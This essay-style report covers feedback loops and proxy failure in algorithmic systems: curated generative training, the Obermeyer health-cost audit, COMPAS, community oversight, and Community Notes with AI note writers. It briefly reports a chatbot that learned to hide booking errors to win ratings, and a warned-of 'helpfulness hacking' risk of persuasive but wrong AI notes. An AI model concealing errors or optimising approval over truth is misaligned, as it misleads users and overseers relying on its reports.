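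The closest experimental evidence probably comes from Williams and colleagues, whose chatbot learned to hide booking errors because simulated users rated it higher when it did. This supports the claim that training on approval can reward concealment. The simulated users never got tired, though, so the experiment didn't test whether the chatbot's output would make them worse judges over time.

### Training on people's favourites

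People can also shape a model's training data by choosing what to keep. Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures for each request, and users pick the one they like. Some of those favourites end up in public datasets, which developers can use to train other models.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when each model trains only on people's favourites from the previous model's outputs. If people choose from a very large batch and training reproduces the favourites perfectly, t rounds have the same effect as the idealised preference training that Shapira and colleagues studied, with an optimisation strength of k = t. A developer who trains each model only on popular pictures is therefore optimising for popularity, even without building a reward model.

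People's mild preferences can quickly come to dominate a model's output. Suppose a model draws equal numbers of landscapes and portraits, and people would choose a landscape over a portrait 60% of the time. Each round of training on their choices multiplies the odds of a landscape by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so after ten rounds 98% of the pictures are landscapes. Choosing from small batches slows this down.

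A picture's reward, r, measures how much people like it. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The rise stops only when every picture has the same reward, which in the long run is the highest that the first model could reach. Variety then survives only among pictures that people like equally. Unlike model collapse through sampling error, this loss of variety would happen even with unlimited data.

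The researchers tested this on small pictures in ten categories, using an image classifier in place of people. When they kept the pictures that looked most like aeroplanes, the model produced almost nothing else within ten rounds. They then kept the pictures the classifier was most confident about, whatever the category. The categories still became more and more uneven because the classifier was more confident about some than others, which shows that a selection rule can reduce variety in ways that nobody chose.

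When real pictures made up two-thirds of the training data, the categories stayed roughly even and the reward still rose. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can drift, but it applies only if the favourites make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of pictures people choose from. With four pictures, that means less than a quarter. Real data may not be enough if some people select pictures maliciously. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model.

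Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, show that disagreement between people can preserve some variety even without real data. In their model, one group makes a share q of the choices and a second group makes the rest. Their favourites don't overlap, and the first model already produces some of each. Under these and a few other conditions, the share of output that suits the first group ends up close to q. How close depends on κ, which limits how strongly each group's choices can reinforce the other's favourites. If q is 70% and κ is 0.1 for both groups, the share ends up between

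(0.7 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 67% and 0.7 / (1 − 0.1) = 78%.

Anything neither group favours still disappears, so people who never take part in the selection may find nothing left that suits them. Ferbach and colleagues note that one widely used set of image ratings came mostly from people in Western, educated and rich societies.

The way choices are combined matters too. In Falahati and colleagues' model, a picture survives if it pleases just one group. *The Alignment Game* (2025) examines what happens when an AI model's owner and the public select its outputs in sequence, and finds that diversity can shrink even if both mean well. The result may be a compromise that offends neither, or an AI model that mostly follows the owner's preferences.

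The proofs by Ferbach and colleagues and by Falahati and colleagues assume that people's preferences stay fixed while the model changes. Glickman and Sharot's results give a reason to doubt this assumption. If people come to like whatever the model shows them most, their choices will reinforce the model's tendencies faster than the proofs predict.

### Keeping some judgements independent

Mitchell and colleagues, like Green, recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the system's. The organisation can then use the first answer as the training label and store any revised answer separately. This prevents the system's answer in the current case from affecting the label, but its answers in earlier cases can still influence the reviewer. Glickman and Sharot's participants answered first in every round, and by the end their first answers were almost as biased as the network's.

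Some labels should therefore come from people who don't use the system. In the child-protection example, caseworkers who had never seen a score would record problems in 10% of the high-scoring homes they visited, instead of 19%, and the difference would show how much the score was distorting the records. An agency could send such a caseworker to a random sample of families, though this would require some extra visits. It could also judge the tool by outcomes that its own staff don't record, as the Colorado trial did with hospital admissions.

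Labels without any AI influence still contain human errors. The first 50 people in Glickman and Sharot's experiment had never seen the network, but the network still amplified their three-point bias to 15 points. Less noise in the labels would probably have reduced this amplification. Only one person labelled each set of faces. Asking several people to judge the same set independently might have helped, but the researchers did not test this.

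Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether users catch them. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. A developer could give less weight to approvals from users who missed the planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that Goodhart's law applies to it too. Users might learn to spot the planted errors and miss the real ones.

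## What can interpretation in context add that a better metric cannot?

The obvious remedy for a failed proxy is a better proxy, such as labels from people who never see the system's output, or a short maths quiz for players of Battleship Numberline. Someone who prefers this remedy can accept everything Goodhart and Campbell wrote about numbers and still distrust human judgement more, because it is slower and has its own biases.

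Manheim describes several ways to make a metric harder to distort. Suppose a city pays its schools according to pupils' scores in reading and arithmetic, so science, art and sport don't affect the payment.

| Technique | What the city does | What it helps prevent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several measures | Adds scores for the other subjects | Schools neglecting whatever the formula omits | More testing, and less clarity about what to aim for |
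| Secrecy | Hides what it will measure | Teaching to the test | Less trust, and schools gradually work out what counts |
| Randomisation | Draws the weight of each subject by lot | Schools betting everything on one subject | A weaker link between good work and reward, which looks unfair |
| Choosing afterwards | Sets the weights once the results are in | Planning around a known formula | Late feedback, and room for favouritism |
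| A fixed standard | Pays for reaching a pass mark, with nothing extra above it | Extreme pressure to raise scores | Complacency once schools reach the mark |

The city can reduce some of these problems, for example by publishing a list of possible measures in advance and letting an outside body choose only their weights. Others are harder to avoid. If pupils can cheat on one test, they can probably cheat on five. Adding the scores together can also mislead. An area that serves every group of pupils better may still rank lower overall if more of its pupils come from groups that tend to score low.

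Manheim writes mainly about people, and secrecy and randomisation work differently on a learning algorithm. Even if the formula is secret, the algorithm can find what raises its reward by trial and error. If the weights vary at random, it will learn over many rounds to maximise the average reward, much as it would with fixed weights. Secrecy still helps if developers keep one measure out of the reward and use it only as a check.

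Manheim argues from examples and does not test the techniques against each other. He also recommends steps that a formula can't perform, such as agreeing on the goal and working out how the measure relates to it.

### Reliable numbers and valid ones

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses three terms from the social sciences. A *construct* is something people care about but cannot observe directly, such as how good a teacher is. An *operationalisation* is the rule that turns the construct into a number, such as the change in her pupils' test scores. *Construct validity* is how well the number captures the construct and suits the purpose it is used for.

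A measure also needs to be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when what it measures hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much, so the score was probably measuring something else.

But a reliable measure can still be wrong, like bathroom scales that always read five kilos too high. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that judge other models' output. A judge that favours long answers might give an answer the same mark every time but still measure length as well as quality.

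### When cost stood in for need

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

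The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not her race, to predict her medical costs in the next. At the hospital in the study, a patient whose score was in the top 3% was automatically marked for enrolment. If her score was lower but above the 55th percentile, her doctor received information about her and considered whether to enrol her.

Outside researchers can seldom see how commercial software works, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, its predictions and the patients' later costs and medical records. The main sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The researchers checked whether a score meant the same thing for both groups, so that at any score r,

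average outcome for Black patients = average outcome for White patients.

The algorithm came close to passing when the outcome was cost, but failed when it was illness. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 a year and care for White patients cost $4,995. At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

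Both results are possible because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but insurance doesn't provide transport to the clinic or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to discrimination and lower trust in the health system. Even a perfect forecast of costs would therefore have underestimated Black patients' needs.

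A simpler check could have missed this, because Black patients made up 12% of the sample but about 18% of those the algorithm marked for enrolment, which might look generous. Jacobs and Wallach treat the 18% as a warning sign, but it is one only because the Black patients were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects, and the audit's figures suggest an answer for each.

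| Aspect | Question | Answer for the health scores |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, because sicker patients usually cost more |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, because costs also depend on access to care |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the construct? | Partly, but the relationship with chronic illness differed by race |
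| Discriminant | Does it pick up something it shouldn't? | Yes, because equally ill Black and White patients had different costs |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that the model doesn't use? | Not equally well, since blood pressure differed at the same score |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded beliefs about the construct? | Not here, since average scores were almost equal despite a large gap in health |
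| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Some healthier White patients qualify ahead of sicker Black patients |

An engineer who only tested how well the model predicted costs would have seen none of the failures in this table.

### Changing the label

To estimate how much this mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation around the threshold for automatic enrolment. Whenever a White patient just above the threshold was healthier than a Black patient just below it, they swapped the two, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of patients above the threshold who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

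That simulation used patients' actual illnesses, but a working model has to predict them, so the researchers also trained three models on the hospital's data. The models differed only in their label, the outcome each learned to predict. The researchers tested them on patients they had held back from training.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
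|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The illness model nearly doubled the share of Black patients compared with the cost model, though the share remained far below 46.5%. The illness model was also somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. The choice of label therefore depends on what the hospital wants the programme to achieve.

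Case review had done little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have made the figure 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so these figures don't measure doctors' judgement alone. But a doctor considering one patient at a time would struggle to notice that Black patients tend to be sicker than other patients with the same score.

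The researchers then contacted the software's maker, which repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Interpretation or measurement?

The audit partly supports the case for better metrics, because the remedy, a new label, would have changed who got help far more than the doctors' review did.

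Predicting costs more accurately would not have solved the problem. An industry evaluation had judged ten leading algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted costs, so competition on that test would have rewarded better cost forecasts, even if they did not better identify patients who needed care. Someone first had to ask what the hospital wanted the costs to represent, and whether patients who need care always receive it.

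Researchers had known for at least two decades that less money is spent on Black patients' care than on that of White patients with similar needs. The audit connected that knowledge to a particular algorithm and measured the effect, which gave the algorithm's maker a result it could check. The auditors needed interpretation to decide what to measure, and they needed measurement to confirm their suspicion and find out how large the problem was.

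The new label is also flawed, because a chronic illness enters the records only if someone diagnoses it, so patients with poor access to care may still look healthier than they are. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, describes a model that was supposed to predict strokes from medical records. Its best predictors included accidental injuries and colonoscopies, which are unlikely causes of stroke. The model was largely identifying people who used health care often, because they were more likely to get a diagnosis. A doctor could spot that by reading the list of predictors, even if the model's accuracy looked good.

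The hospital also wanted to find the patients who would *benefit* most, and assumed that these were the ones with the greatest needs. The audit improved the measure of need without testing that assumption. To test it, the hospital would have to compare similar patients inside and outside the programme, ideally after assigning them at random. The study is evidence of a bad proxy rather than of a feedback loop, because the researchers did not follow the scores through repeated rounds of enrolment and retraining.

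When people disagree about the construct itself, better measurement can't settle the argument. COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. Journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than White defendants. The maker replied that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

Both claims can be true. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, and 50 people in the first and 20 in the second go on to reoffend. In each group, the tool identifies 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of those it rates as high risk do so. It wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who won't reoffend, or 20%, but only 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5%. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot give them the same error rates and also have its scores mean the same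 thing for both. Jacobs and Wallach argue that deciding which to equalise is a choice about values, and that mathematical language can hide this decision from the people it affects.

### Why data travels

A hospital could keep adding variables to its metric for context such as transport and trust in doctors, but *The Limits of Data* (Nguyen, 2024) argues that this approach has a limit. Large institutions need numbers that strangers can collect, understand and combine, so people remove whatever a stranger wouldn't understand.

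When Nguyen marks an essay, he writes comments that draw on months of conversation with the student and gives a letter grade. An employer can compare thousands of grades but could do little with thousands of sets of comments. Land measurement changed in a similar way. A "hide" was enough land to support an average family, so an assessor had to know about the soil, the fish and the effects of drought. An acre is less informative about what the land can provide, but a distant official can use it.

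This loss of context can reverse the meaning of a result. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied a report in which the US State Department judged countries' efforts against sex trafficking by how many traffickers they convicted. Reducing poverty tends to reduce trafficking, which leaves fewer traffickers to convict, so a country that succeeded in this way would appear to be failing.

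Nguyen once asked an AI researcher why a project to make "good art" used hours of Netflix viewing as its target. The researcher offered to use a better large dataset if Nguyen could show him one. Nguyen thinks such a dataset is very unlikely to exist, because judging art takes knowledge that doesn't scale. That doesn't justify relying on viewing hours, since even a survey of what people valued might be better. But the survey would also need interpretation, because "good" means different things to a child and a critic watching the same cartoon.

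### How to interpret a metric

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, propose using several metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts and involving the people most affected. Thomas had earlier warned against collapsing the metrics into a single score. To judge how a technology company treats women, for example, she would look at promotion and departures as well as hiring, and listen to people who work there. An outside audit also helps, as the health study shows, because a company may never test the assumption behind its product.

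A hospital could put these ideas into practice in four steps:

1. **Record how the metric should lead to the goal.** For the health algorithm, someone might write: "The patients who cost most need the most care, and those who need the most care will benefit most from extra help." Each half of that sentence is an assumption that staff can check.
2. **Ask what would look wrong if the metric were failing.** If costs understate some people's needs, there should be very ill patients with low bills. Manheim recommends a "pre-mortem", in which people imagine that the metric has already failed and work out how. They should do this before they see the results, so that they can't adjust their expectations to fit.
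3. **Place examples beside the numbers.** Reviewers need to see some of the highest scores, some random cases, and some cases where two measures disagree. Random cases alone can easily miss a rare problem, but sorting patients by the gap between illness and cost would find those who are very ill and have low bills. In Battleship Numberline, a screenshot on the dashboard might have been enough.
4. **Let the reviewers change the metric.** They need the authority to replace the label or suspend the score. Otherwise their concerns may have no effect, as happened when testers felt uneasy about GPT-4o. Manheim also advises setting a date for the next review and deciding which events should trigger an earlier one.

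The evidence for this procedure consists mainly of cases. Thomas and Uminsky argue from case studies, and Manheim and Nguyen also rely on examples. The comparison of labels is a controlled test of models on past records, so it shows whom each model would have selected, but not whether anyone's health would have improved. The Colorado child-protection trial is stronger evidence that people can use a score well when they discuss it in context. However, it tested decisions about individual families, and it was not the teams' job to question what the score predicted.

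### How interpretation can fail

Interpretation takes time, as Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge. A team that changes a website's button colour every day can't hold a long discussion about each version. Manheim suggests matching the effort to the importance of the metric and the harm it could do, so metrics for hospital care would get much more effort than metrics for button colours.

Interpretation is also hard to repeat. Two police officers might disagree about whether a driver seems impaired, but with breathalysers they will get about the same reading. The blood alcohol limit of 0.08% is still a crude test of whether someone can drive safely, because alcohol affects people differently. Consistency also protects people from favouritism. The US Congress pushed the National Endowment for the Arts towards measuring success by ticket sales because it worried about nepotism in expert funding decisions.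 Ticket sales are a poor measure of art, but the worry was reasonable, and Nguyen accepts that trusting local experts can lead to corruption.

A more serious problem is that people can interpret a number to suit themselves. If trafficking convictions fall, a minister can credit her work against poverty even if the real reason is that police have stopped investigating. Someone would have to check whether poverty had fallen and whether charities were seeing fewer victims. An interpretation therefore needs evidence, and often the best evidence is another measurement.

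The temptation grows when the reviewers' own pay or reputation depends on the result. A manager whose bonus is tied to the hospital's costs has a reason to find those costs meaningful. Expert judgements can also become targets themselves. American insurers may pay to treat panic disorder but not generalised anxiety, so a clinician has an incentive to record panic disorder for a patient who couldn't otherwise afford help. If she does, the diagnosis in the database will be wrong even if she understands the patient well.

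Reviewers can guard against this by writing down in advance what would change their minds, and by reading the same cases separately before comparing notes. It also helps if some reviewers have nothing to gain from the answer. Obermeyer and colleagues finished their analysis before contacting the algorithm's maker, and took no money from the company, even when they later worked with it on the new label.

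## What can affected communities see that operators miss?

Reviewers with nothing to gain from a system can judge it fairly, but they may not know what it is like to live with. When a navigation app sends drivers down a quiet street, it logs shorter journeys but nothing about the residents, because they aren't using it. The residents know about the noise and the children who no longer play outside.

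Residents can also dispute the system's goal. An engineer might answer their complaints by measuring journey times more accurately, but they want to know why the app counts four minutes of a driver's time and not their lost sleep. Community analysis is useful because people subject to a system notice effects that never enter its data, and can question its purpose as well as its measure. They may still be wrong about causes. A resident can see that traffic has grown without knowing whether the app or a closed bridge is responsible.

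### Who counts, and who decides?

The quiet street example comes from *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020). Stray wants companies to say whose well-being they are trying to improve before they change anything. If they treat all users as one community, the average over a billion people can rise while life gets worse in one city, and people who don't use the product aren't counted.

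Stray proposes that a company first identify a community, then choose a well-being measure with that community's help. The measure becomes a target for the staff who run the system, and often for the algorithm too. The company then checks whether people's lives have improved and changes the measure if necessary. It publishes what it is doing throughout the process.

In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) asks who should decide when a system affects a whole society. A pilot who supervises an autopilot serves a goal that everyone on board shares, but a driverless car setting that protects passengers may put pedestrians at greater risk. Society then has to agree on how to trade one value against another, and on who gains and who loses. Rahwan defines "society in the loop" as "human in the loop" plus a social contract. He suggests surveys to find out what people value, voting methods to combine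 their preferences, and auditors to check how the algorithm behaves.

Rahwan takes seriously the journalist Walter Lippmann's objection that the public can't know enough to make policy, but he replies that experts can supply facts without dictating a society's values. This division of labour is sensible, but it doesn't settle who should decide when a company and the public disagree.

In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell looked at recommenders that companies had modified to serve values such as fairness and well-being. They found that the companies had seldom involved users or other affected people.

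### Can a well-being indicator escape Campbell's law?

Musikanski, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Community Well-being*, called for research on using well-being measures to assess AI. Governments already collect many of these measures. The Better Life Index of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for example, covers life expectancy, air pollution, voter turnout and whether people feel safe walking alone at night.

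A social media company doesn't collect figures such as a city's life satisfaction, so it can't easily tamper with them. It can't easily optimise them either, because they arrive slowly and its website may be only a small part of the reason they fall. *Challenging social media threats using collective well-being-aware recommendation algorithms* proposes systems that maximise collective well-being, but concedes that current definitions of it are hard to estimate from live data.

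So companies build a faster substitute, which is how Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" began. Facebook asked a panel of thousands of people which content they had found most meaningful, then used a model to predict such interactions for everyone else. It accepted a drop in use, telling investors that changes to video had cut time on the site by about 5%. But Stray found no record that the company had consulted the people it meant to help, and no public evaluation of whether they felt better. The ranking built on the new measure ended up rewarding outrage.

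Campbell's law applies to well-being indicators too, and Stray doesn't claim otherwise. He warns that a fall in measured polarisation may only mean that minority voices have gone quiet. An algorithm could also raise voter turnout by frightening people. Stray's remedy is to keep monitoring the measures and changing them. The slow, official indicators could still serve as an outside check.

### The Los Angeles campaign

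The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a group of residents and activists, did its own analysis of predictive policing in Los Angeles. It used records requests and a lawsuit to obtain documents about two programmes, PredPol and LASER. LASER gave people points for things such as gang membership, and one more for each recent stop in which an officer filled out an interview card. Officers then watched the people with the most points.

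A man on the list could therefore be stopped because of his score, and the stop would raise it. He could notice that officers kept coming back without running a simulation. In a 2018 report, the coalition combined the documents with residents' experiences. It wanted the city to scrap the programmes rather than repair their data.

The police department's inspector general then reviewed both programmes. In March 2019, he reported that officers had chosen people for LASER's lists inconsistently, and that he could not tell from the available data whether PredPol reduced crime. The department ended LASER the following month. It dropped PredPol in April 2020, but the chief, Michel Moore, said the reason was the pandemic's financial pressure.

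The coalition saw this as its victory, and the campaign probably made PredPol harder to defend. But the department never said it had accepted the argument. A police force that drops software to save money can buy something similar when its budget recovers.

### Sharing out donated food

A less adversarial case is WeBuildAI, a method that Lee and co-authors published in 2019. They worked with a non-profit whose volunteer drivers take donated food to local charities. As Stray describes it, people from each group involved worked with the researchers to build models of their own preferences. A model might weigh a driver's travel time against a neighbourhood's poverty and the time since a charity last received food. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible charities, and a voting rule picks which one gets the food.

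The rule was a Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking. With three charities, first place is worth two points, second place one and third place none. Suppose three models rank a nearby charity first and a poorer one second, while two models rank the poorer one first and the nearby one last. The poorer charity wins by seven points to six because no model ranked it last, even though most of the models preferred the nearby one.

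Lee and co-authors reported that participants felt their models represented their beliefs, and that the process exposed inconsistencies in how the non-profit's staff had been making decisions. Participants had real influence, but over a fairly easy question, because everyone wanted the food delivered and nobody was asking whether the system should exist. Stray leaves open whether the method would work on a large commercial platform.

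### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot on Twitter. Volunteers write notes on posts that they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain how the algorithm decides which ones to show to everybody. It predicts each rating, where 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful", as

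predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

- **μ** is how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- **i_u** is how much more generous this particular rater is.
- **f_u** is the rater's viewpoint and **f_n** is the note's slant. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.
- **i_n** is the note's helpfulness score, the approval that generosity and viewpoint don't explain.

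The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from the pattern of their ratings, without any data on their politics. In practice, a negative viewpoint score (f_u) tends to mean a rater is left-leaning, and a positive one right-leaning.

To fit these numbers, the algorithm minimises

Σ(rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15(i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03(f_u² + f_n²).

The penalty on the i terms is five times the penalty on the f terms, so the algorithm attributes approval to viewpoint where possible. In the 2022 version, a note appeared publicly if i_n was at least 0.40 and counted as unhelpful if i_n was −0.08 or lower. Notes with scores in between needed more ratings.

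Here is an invented example, with μ = 0.2, equally generous raters, viewpoints of −1 or +1, and the penalties left out.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 70% | 100% |
| Share of right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 70% | 10% |
| Left-leaning share of its raters | 50% | 90% |
| Overall approval | 70% | 91% |
| Slant, f_n | 0 | −0.45 |
| Helpfulness score, i_n | 0.50 | 0.35 |

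Birdwatch's original rule, which required 84% approval, would have shown note B and withheld note A. The newer algorithm does the opposite. People often approve of a misleading note because it fits what they already believe, and an organised group can produce a large majority. Approval from people who usually disagree with one another is harder to get. Ranking notes by this cross-group approval is known as bridging.

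Bridging has its own feedback loop. After a first round of scoring, the algorithm removes raters if fewer than 66% of their early ratings matched its provisional verdicts, then scores the notes again. This test and a similar one for people who write notes removed about half of all raters. The filtering keeps out careless and malicious people, but it also reduces the influence of anyone who often disagrees with the result.

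In a survey of Twitter users, people who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the figure was 22%. Twitter had used that survey to choose between algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the winner's effect. In a later survey with different notes, the reduction was 26%. The researchers found no significant effect when they asked whether a tweet was "accurate" instead of whether people agreed with its claim.

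### Slowing a post that has already spread

In Twitter's own randomised tests, people who could see a community note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet it. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that a post on X gets 46.1% fewer reposts, 44.1% fewer likes, 21.9% fewer replies and 13.5% fewer views after a note appears on it.

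*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that one group of researchers first found that Community Notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61%, but later found that the notes had no effect on engagement with misinformation.

Delay could explain some of the conflict. If a post gets 80% of its reposts before a note arrives, cutting the remainder by 46% reduces the total by only 9%. Most notes also never appear. A note effectively needs ten ratings before it can be shown, and even among human-written notes that get enough attention to judge, only about one in ten reaches "helpful" status.

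### Notes written by AI

In September 2025, X began allowing AI systems to propose notes. These systems work from lists of posts that users have flagged, either explicitly or by asking questions such as whether a post is true. Human volunteers still do all the rating.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI note writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. When the same person rated both kinds of note on a post, 71% of the comparisons were ties.

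The AI's notes became publicly visible less often than the human notes (13% compared with 18%). They usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. Raters were also more likely to mark them as unnecessary, often because the AI had corrected a joke. On average, raters gave "unnecessary" as a reason in 37% of the critical ratings of an AI note, compared with 26% for a human note.

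AI note writing has since grown quickly. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, which the researchers' own team at SpaceXAI operates. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that became visible, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. The number of notes shown each day has risen 86% since just before AI writers arrived, but a comparison over time can't show how much of the increase AI writers caused.

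Speed remains a problem. Posts on the most selective list that AI writers receive have a median age of ten hours. The broadest list lowers the median to three hours but includes far more posts that don't need a note.

### Does training on approval create a new loop?

It does, in the sense of a closed loop. The Community Writer goes through these steps:

1. A model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, and the writer skips many of the rest.
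2. Two language models draft notes. One has had extra training on what raters previously found helpful.
3. Other models discard drafts that they expect raters to reject. One of them compares each draft with up to 200 of the system's own recent successes and failures.
4. Volunteers rate the notes that remain. Once a note has three ratings, another model checks it every minute and deletes it if it looks unlikely to succeed.
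5. The ratings become data for later versions.

X also lets AI writers submit more notes if their notes win approval. A writer with a net success rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. Even a developer who never trains on ratings therefore has a strong reason to pursue good ones.

Approval is a proxy for whether a note is true and useful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), a proposal written partly by X staff before the launch, warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI learns to write persuasive but wrong notes. It also warned that notes could become bland and uniform, that there could be too many for volunteers to rate, and that human writers could lose interest.

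The first step, a filter, could create a gap like the one in police records. If the system skips a post and no person writes a note on it, the post is recorded as never having received a helpful note, even if it needed one. Human notes reveal some of these mistakes, much as residents' calls do in policing. On the broadest list, the filter reduces coverage of posts with helpful human notes from 73% to 56%, so it discards about a quarter of those the list had covered. If people stopped writing notes, fewer of these mistakes would be found.

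Deletion hides errors in a similar way, because a deleted note never gets the later ratings that might have saved it.

None of this shows a runaway loop. People contribute new judgements in every round, and a writer has to satisfy people with different viewpoints, which makes simple flattery less effective. Another filter checks a note's sources against screenshots. But Miller and colleagues measure success by approval, views and the use of volunteers' time. They don't report whether the notes are accurate, or whether accuracy changes as the writer learns. They cite an earlier study in which 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes.

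Miller and colleagues' evidence about human writers is also ambiguous. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% have only AI notes. They take this to mean that people saw the AI's note and were satisfied, but people may also have arrived too late to bother writing one, or given up writing notes.

### Objections to participation

The people who take part may not resemble the people affected. Rating notes or attending a police commission meeting takes spare time. Birdwatch's bridging algorithm helps, because a viewpoint doesn't gain influence simply by having more raters. But the 2022 version placed viewpoints on a single line, which in practice is mostly left to right, so a disagreement between, say, deaf and hearing users might not show up. In the Birdwatch surveys, nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. An organisation can recruit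 people at random and pay them for their time, but it still has to decide which population to recruit from.

Pay matters too, because Community Notes depends on volunteers whose ratings now also train a company's AI. Miller and colleagues treat volunteers' attention as scarce and argue that it is satisfying to rate a note that goes on to appear. By their count, a rating of a Community Writer note has a 29% chance of contributing to a visible note, compared with 17% for a rating of a note by the best human writers. Using volunteers' time efficiently is considerate, but it doesn't pay them or give them a say in what their work is used for.

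A company may also offer participation instead of power, holding workshops and then doing what it had already planned. The volunteers on X have some power, since no note appears without their approval, but they don't set the thresholds or decide how the site ranks the posts that need correcting. The Los Angeles residents had no formal power and had to sue for information. A useful test is whether participants can change or stop anything without the operator's consent.

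A community can be wrong. A majority may want more patrols in a neighbourhood it dislikes. People on both sides of politics can share a false belief, and bridging would then approve a false note. Bridging can also suppress true notes: Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that if the two sides agree on nothing important, the algorithm might select good notes only on trivial subjects, although they say they had not seen this happen.

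Communities can be wrong about a system, but so can its operators, and the people affected have more reason to look for the operators' mistakes. Residents' reports are strongest as evidence of what is happening to them, and someone can check those reports against patrol logs or traffic counts. Logs can't determine what a system should be for, and the people who live with the consequences have a claim to be heard on that question even when they are outvoted.

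## How is a harmful loop detected and stopped in a running system?

People affected by a system may be the first to notice a harmful loop, but the system's operator usually has the data to confirm it and the power to stop it. The operator can still easily miss one. An example is the lender that charged borrowers more when its model predicted more defaults. The higher payments raised the default rate from 10% to 20%. By then the model also predicted 20%, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

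To detect the loop, the lender has to trace how its predictions affect the data it later collects, keep some data that the predictions can't affect, and compare the two sets of data over time. It also has to decide in advance who may stop the model, and check afterwards that this ended the loop.

### Mapping the loop

The lender can trace each effect of the model's output through to the training data. For example, the interest rate can affect whether borrowers miss payments, and refusals leave gaps in the repayment records.

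*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) recommends keeping a record that links the source data to the prediction, decision, action, effect and new data that follow. With this record, the lender could see which prediction had set the rate on a loan that defaulted. Nobody can see this from training data that contain only the borrower's features and the default.

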